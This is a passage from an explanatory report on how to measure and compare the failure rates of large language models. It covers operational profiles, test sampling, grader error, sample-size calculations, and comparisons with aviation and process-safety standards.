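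There is less evidence on whether people catch the errors they do look for. The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, found that people tend to follow incorrect advice from automated systems, either because they overlook signs of an error or because they assume the system's judgment is better than their own, according to Computer Weekly. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people often accepted wrong answers even when their task was to check them. Neither finding shows how detection changes as errors become rarer. Testing that would require giving people the same kinds of error at different frequencies.

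Fluent writing probably makes errors harder to spot. In Manrique and colleagues' test, scores for relevance and correctness were negatively correlated, so an answer that seemed to address the question well was no more likely to be right. Forum AI reported that the answers that looked most professional and had the strongest-looking citations were also the most likely to contain buried factual errors. Length may explain part of this, because a polished answer with many citations usually makes more claims. Readers who use presentation to decide which answers to check will tend to skip the ones most likely to contain errors.

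## Designing a test that would settle the question

Benchmarks measure errors on chosen questions, and counts of court cases or complaints don't include the total number of uses needed to calculate a failure rate. Users can't use either to predict how often a model will fail on their own requests. Xingyu Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that reliability is a property of a model in a stated use, and that a benchmark score alone can't establish it.

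The argument comes from ordinary software. Two companies can run the same program and have different failure rates because one more often enters inputs that trigger a fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, called it a truism that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another.

Engineers describe how a system is used with an operational profile, which lists the kinds of request it receives and how often each occurs. The failure rate for that use is the sum of P(x) × F(x) over all kinds of request, where P(x) is the share of requests of kind x and F(x) is the chance that the model fails on one. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies this idea to language models with a method called HIP-LLM. In its evaluation, GPT-4o scored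 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If nine tenths of a user's requests resembled the first set and the rest resembled the second, the failure rate would be about 13%. With the opposite mix, it would be about 41%.

A model that fails less often than another on every kind of request is more reliable for everyone, so comparing the two doesn't require a profile. The profile matters when a newer model does better on some kinds of request and worse on others, as o3-mini did on the cleaned benchmarks.

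### Hunting for faults and estimating a failure rate

Zhao distinguishes two purposes of testing. Debug testing looks for failures so that developers can fix their causes, and it deliberately favours hard or suspicious cases. Acceptance testing treats the system as if already in use and estimates how often it will fail. Zhao compares debug testing to driving lessons, where the instructor repeats whatever the learner does badly, and acceptance testing to the driving exam.

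A long list of faults doesn't imply a high failure rate. In a 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, E. N. Adams found that about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. On 1,000 machines running all the time, such a fault would appear about once every five years. In Zhao's illustration, fixing 100 of these faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing a single fault that appears once in five years of use prevents 0.2. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, calls Adams's data set tiny, but it is one of the few public ones that record how much people used the software. IBM had that information because it charged by machine use.

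Gary Marcus's lists of failed prompts and the mislabelled possum came from deliberate searches for faults. Critics could keep finding new examples for years while the failure rate falls. A developer could also fix hundreds of published examples without changing what most users experience.

A test that favours difficult cases can still estimate a failure rate if the tester knows how the test differs from real use. Suppose long documents make up 5% of a company's requests but half of a 2,000-request test. The model fails on 40 of the 1,000 long documents and 10 of the other 1,000 requests. The raw failure rate is 2.5%, but weighting the two groups by their share of real requests gives 0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 1.2%. Weighting can't correct for kinds of request that the test left out.

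### Collecting requests and writing the grading rules

The test should start with a few specific uses. Zhao's example is a customer-support assistant that reads a summary of the customer's account and the company's policies and answers billing questions, but can't change anything in the account. Legal research and programming could be two more. For each use, the organisers would draw requests at random from a company's records.

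A sample drawn from records of real requests may leave out the most sensitive ones because of privacy rules, and may include very few of the rare but important kinds. Hundreds of customers may ask about the same billing fault on the same day, so the organisers should draw only one request per incident. Recorded conversations are hard to reuse because a customer's second message responds to the first answer, and a different model would have answered differently. The organisers would have to test single requests or use a simulated customer, which can make its own mistakes.

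People also change what they ask as models improve. In the earlier example of users who gave a better model harder work, the two models' error rates would be 8.5% and 4.25% on the older mix of requests, and 19% and 9.5% on the newer mix. The test should therefore use requests from both an early and a recent period and report both results.

The organisers would then freeze the sample. They could publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the requests, so that outsiders can later check that nobody replaced the difficult ones. The sample can still leak, because testing a model on its developer's servers means sending the developer the requests. The organisers should therefore run all the models within a few days and never reuse the sample for a later model. They should also avoid requests that people have already sent to a developer's chatbot, since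 the developer may have trained on them.

Before any model answers, two experts should independently write down what a correct answer must contain, and a third should settle their disagreements. If the experts still can't agree on a request, the organisers can leave it out but should report how many they dropped, because disputed requests are probably harder than average. Label errors distort measurements of calibration as well as accuracy. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the 24 faulty airline tasks from τ-bench, calibration improved too, since an agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

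### Running old and new models together

Retired models are the hardest practical problem. Once a company withdraws a model, outsiders can run it only with the company's help. Some old models remain available for years, and Faghih and colleagues could still include GPT-3.5 in a study published in 2026. Anyone with suitable hardware can run open models such as BLOOM, but these were not always the best of their time. Saved answers from old benchmarks don't help, because those benchmarks used different questions.

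A developer may keep an old model but not the product built around it. Zhao lists the system prompt, document retrieval, filters and routing among the factors that can affect a service's reliability. The main comparison should therefore give every model the same harness and the same documents. Sharing the documents also prevents a 2022 model from failing just because a request concerns a 2025 event. A second comparison of complete products would be closer to what users experience, but it could include only services that someone has preserved in full.

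The test should give each model every request in five different wordings. Faghih and colleagues showed that this is stricter than repeating one wording. But paraphrases written by a model may not resemble what people type, and Zhao points out that each wording should also appear as often as it does in real use. Support records could supply different customers' descriptions of the same problem, and people would then check these for differences in meaning.

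Each model should run at the settings its users would have. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce random variation, because this changes the model's behaviour and may not make the score more precise. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, it always gives its more probable answer, so it gets the same half of the questions right every time. The average stays at 50%, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the questions can't reduce it.

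The graders should record each answer as correct, wrong or declined. The rules should state in advance whether declining counts as a failure, because a company may want the model to pass a difficult billing dispute to a human employee. The organisers should ask for the model's confidence in a separate message after it answers, so that the request can't influence the answer. Some models from 2022 may not give a usable number, and the organisers should report that as missing data instead of guessing one.

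### Fallible graders and severe failures

Eight models answering 2,300 requests in five wordings would produce 92,000 answers for each use. Experts can't read that many, so a language model would have to grade most of them. If p is the true failure rate, f the share of correct answers that the grader fails, and m the share of wrong answers that it misses, then

measured failure rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

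With f at 1% and m at 10%, a true error rate of 2% is measured as 2.8%, and a true error rate of 1% is measured as 1.9%. Halving the true error rate therefore lowers the measured rate by only about a third.

If people measured f and m accurately, the organisers could solve the formula for p. But finding no grading mistakes in 300 correct answers shows only that f is probably below 1%, a bound as large as the failure rate itself. It would be better for people to check every answer the grader fails, about 2,000 to 2,500 at these rates, plus a random sample of the passes to estimate how many failures the grader missed. Using several models as graders wouldn't solve this, because they can share a misconception.

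Experts should also rate each failure's severity without knowing which model made it. In Zhao's example, severe failures include materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account data and false claims that a problem has been solved. The organisers should report the rate of severe failures separately, with its own margin of error, because a single catastrophe could decide the comparison if they weighted failures by severity. Zero severe failures in 2,300 independent requests would support a rate below about 0.13%.

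### How many requests the test needs

The 3/n limit for rare disasters also applies to ordinary failures, so if a model has no failures in 3,000 independent trials, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. A model that failed at exactly that rate would have about a 5% chance (0.999^3000) of passing all 3,000. A single failure raises the limit to about 0.16%.

Comparing two models usually takes more data than that if both of them seldom fail. The standard error of the difference between two failure rates, p₁ and p₂, is

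√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n],

where n is the number of requests per model. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 95% level, the difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors.

| Failure rates to tell apart | Independent requests per model |
|---|---|
| 20% and 5% | about 70 |
| 2% and 1% | about 2,300 |
| 1% and 0.5% | about 4,700 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | about 23,500 |

A few requests are therefore enough to confirm a large improvement. The test needs thousands mainly because the best current models may differ by a point or less.

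Giving both models the same requests reduces the number needed if they tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose the older model fails on 2% of requests and the newer one on 1%. If the older model also fails on half of the requests that the newer one fails on, the test needs about 1,600 requests instead of 2,300. If it fails on all of them, the test needs about 800.

Repeating questions helps less than asking new ones, because a model may fail on some questions every time. If a tester asks 300 questions ten times each and the model makes no mistakes, the 3,000 answers support only the conclusion that it always fails on fewer than about 1% of questions. With 3,000 independent questions, that limit would be ten times lower. The extra runs make the estimate for the original 300 questions more precise, but they provide no evidence about other questions.

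In Miller's example of questions whose difficulty is evenly spread, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and asking it six times cuts the variance by five ninths. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that when two models answer the same questions, random variation in their answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, which makes repeats more useful. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, two models must typically differ by about 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant. Comparing the models question by question and averaging repeated answers lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

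Related questions cause the same problem as repeats. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error was about three times as large, so the test was only as informative as roughly 1,000 independent questions. The five wordings of one request should also count as a single group. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. A difference reported as 2.8 standard errors would then be only 1.1 to 1.7, which could easily be chance.

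The organisers should also enter one model twice under different names. *evalci* (2026) points out that two scores for the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. If the analysis finds a significant difference between the two copies, the margins of error are probably too small.

### Which results would favour each side

Before the test, the organisers should publish their planned analysis, the number of requests and the results that would count for each side, and people on both sides should publish predictions. Otherwise the losing side could choose a different measure afterwards, and the organisers could keep adding requests until the result looks significant.

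| Question | Favours the optimists | Favours the sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Have errors fallen? | The 95% interval lies entirely above a halving of the failure rate | The interval lies entirely below a fall of one quarter |
| Has reliability kept up with capability? | Inconsistency falls by at least as large a factor as inability | Inconsistency falls by a clearly smaller factor |
| Is the model good enough for this use? | The upper limit of the failure rate is below the agreed maximum | The lower limit is above the agreed maximum |

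Any other result would leave the question open. For the first question, the sceptics would have to show that any improvement was small, not just fail to find one, because a small test will often miss a real improvement. The result would also have to hold for both the early and the recent mix of requests.

Answering the second question requires a common scale for capability and reliability. One option is to define inability as the share of requests that a model never gets right in five attempts, and inconsistency as the share of the remaining requests that it gets right only some of the time. Suppose the older model gets 700 of 1,000 requests right at least once and 420 right every time. Its inability is 30% and its inconsistency 40%. If the newer model gets 910 right at least once and 819 right every time, its inability is 9% and its inconsistency 10%. Inability has fallen by a factor of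 about 3.3 and inconsistency by a factor of 4, so reliability has kept up with capability. If the newer model instead gets only 637 right every time, its inconsistency is still 30%, which would support Narayanan and Kapoor.

This measure can make a newer model look inconsistent because it has just begun to solve harder requests, even if it has become steadier on the old ones. The organisers should also report its inconsistency on requests that the older model could already answer. They should use one set of the older model's runs to choose those requests and another to score it, so that lucky answers don't count in its favour. They should report discrimination separately, because a model can become more consistent without getting better at warning users about its mistakes.

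For the third question, someone has to choose a maximum failure rate. Zhao's illustrative limit is severe failures in 2.5% of conversations. With 2,300 independent conversations, 44 or fewer severe failures would meet that limit at 95% confidence. With 71 or more, the organisers could conclude that the model fails too often, and any number in between would be inconclusive. In Zhao's example, the estimated failure rate is 1.8% but the upper confidence bound is 2.9%. The company shouldn't accept the service on that evidence, although the true rate may well be below 2.5%. About 700 conversations would give such a result, and doubling that number at the same observed rate would lower the bound to about 2.5%.

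The maximum should also account for who does the work now. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. If employees answered some of the same requests and were graded by the same rules, companies would have a realistic standard for the model.

### What aviation and process safety require

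Safety engineers often need failure rates far below anything this test could establish.

| Requirement | Maximum failure rate | Failure-free evidence needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao's billing example | 2.5% of conversations | about 120 conversations |
| Strictest level for process safety | between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 demands | 30,000 to 300,000 demands |
| Civil aircraft | 1 catastrophic failure condition per billion hours | 3 billion hours |

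The process-safety row refers to safety integrity level 4 in the IEC 61508 standard, for a safety function that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown. Rabanser and colleagues give its limit as 1 in 100,000, but that is the strict end of the usual range.

The aviation figure of one failure per billion hours is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems, and each adds to the risk.

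Littlewood and Strigini also show that a period without failures is weak evidence of future reliability. If a tester starts with no other evidence and sees no failures in t₀ hours, the chance of another t hours without a failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%. A tester who wanted even odds of a billion hours without a failure would first have to observe a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

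Thousands of copies of a language model can run at once, so waiting time is less of an obstacle than it is in testing aircraft. The organisers would still need enough independent, realistic requests and a correct grade for each. Running Claude Opus 4.8 on Legal Research Bench costs about $3 per question. At that rate, 3,000 questions would cost $9,000, 300,000 would cost $900,000, and three billion would cost $9 billion, before anyone checks the answers.

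According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Engineers also rely on simple designs, small changes to proven systems, and mathematical proofs about the software. Littlewood and Strigini find that even these provide limited confidence in complex programs. Developers of language models have less evidence of this kind, since each generation is a large change and nobody can fully explain how the models reach their answers. A perfect result on the proposed test would therefore be far from sufficient for uses that need aviation's level of safety, though it could be enough for billing support.

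Average failure rates also don't measure how often a model fails under attack, because attackers choose the requests most likely to cause a failure. Zhao therefore treats security as a separate question that needs its own tests.

### Existing efforts that come close

Several projects already do parts of this.

| Project | What it does | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| HIP-LLM | Calculates failure rates for a given operational profile | Profiles measured from real use |
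| Rabanser and colleagues | Repeat and reword agent tasks, and record confidence and severity | Real requests, models from before 2024, and human checks of the safety judge |
| Faghih and colleagues | Test many checked wordings of each question | Real requests and most frontier models |
| Humanity's First Exam | Repeats and varies easy tasks for current frontier models | A stated use and archived models |
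| Legal Research Bench | Uses lawyers' questions with detailed grading criteria | Repeated runs and models from before 2026 |

Rabanser and colleagues come closest to the procedure this test needs, but they used only two benchmarks, with one harness per benchmark, so their results may not carry over to other work. Zhao's plan covers more of the problem, including changing profiles and unreliable judges, but nobody has yet tested it as a whole. Zhao also leaves agents for future work, because an agent's earlier actions change the conditions for its later ones.

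Most of the methods exist, but the data are harder to get. Companies that use the models have the records of real requests, and developers control most of the retired frontier models. Without the old models, an independent group could still test each new model when it comes out, using a fresh sample of requests from the same use. That would measure progress from now on, but a comparison with 2022 would still depend on developers giving access to the old models.
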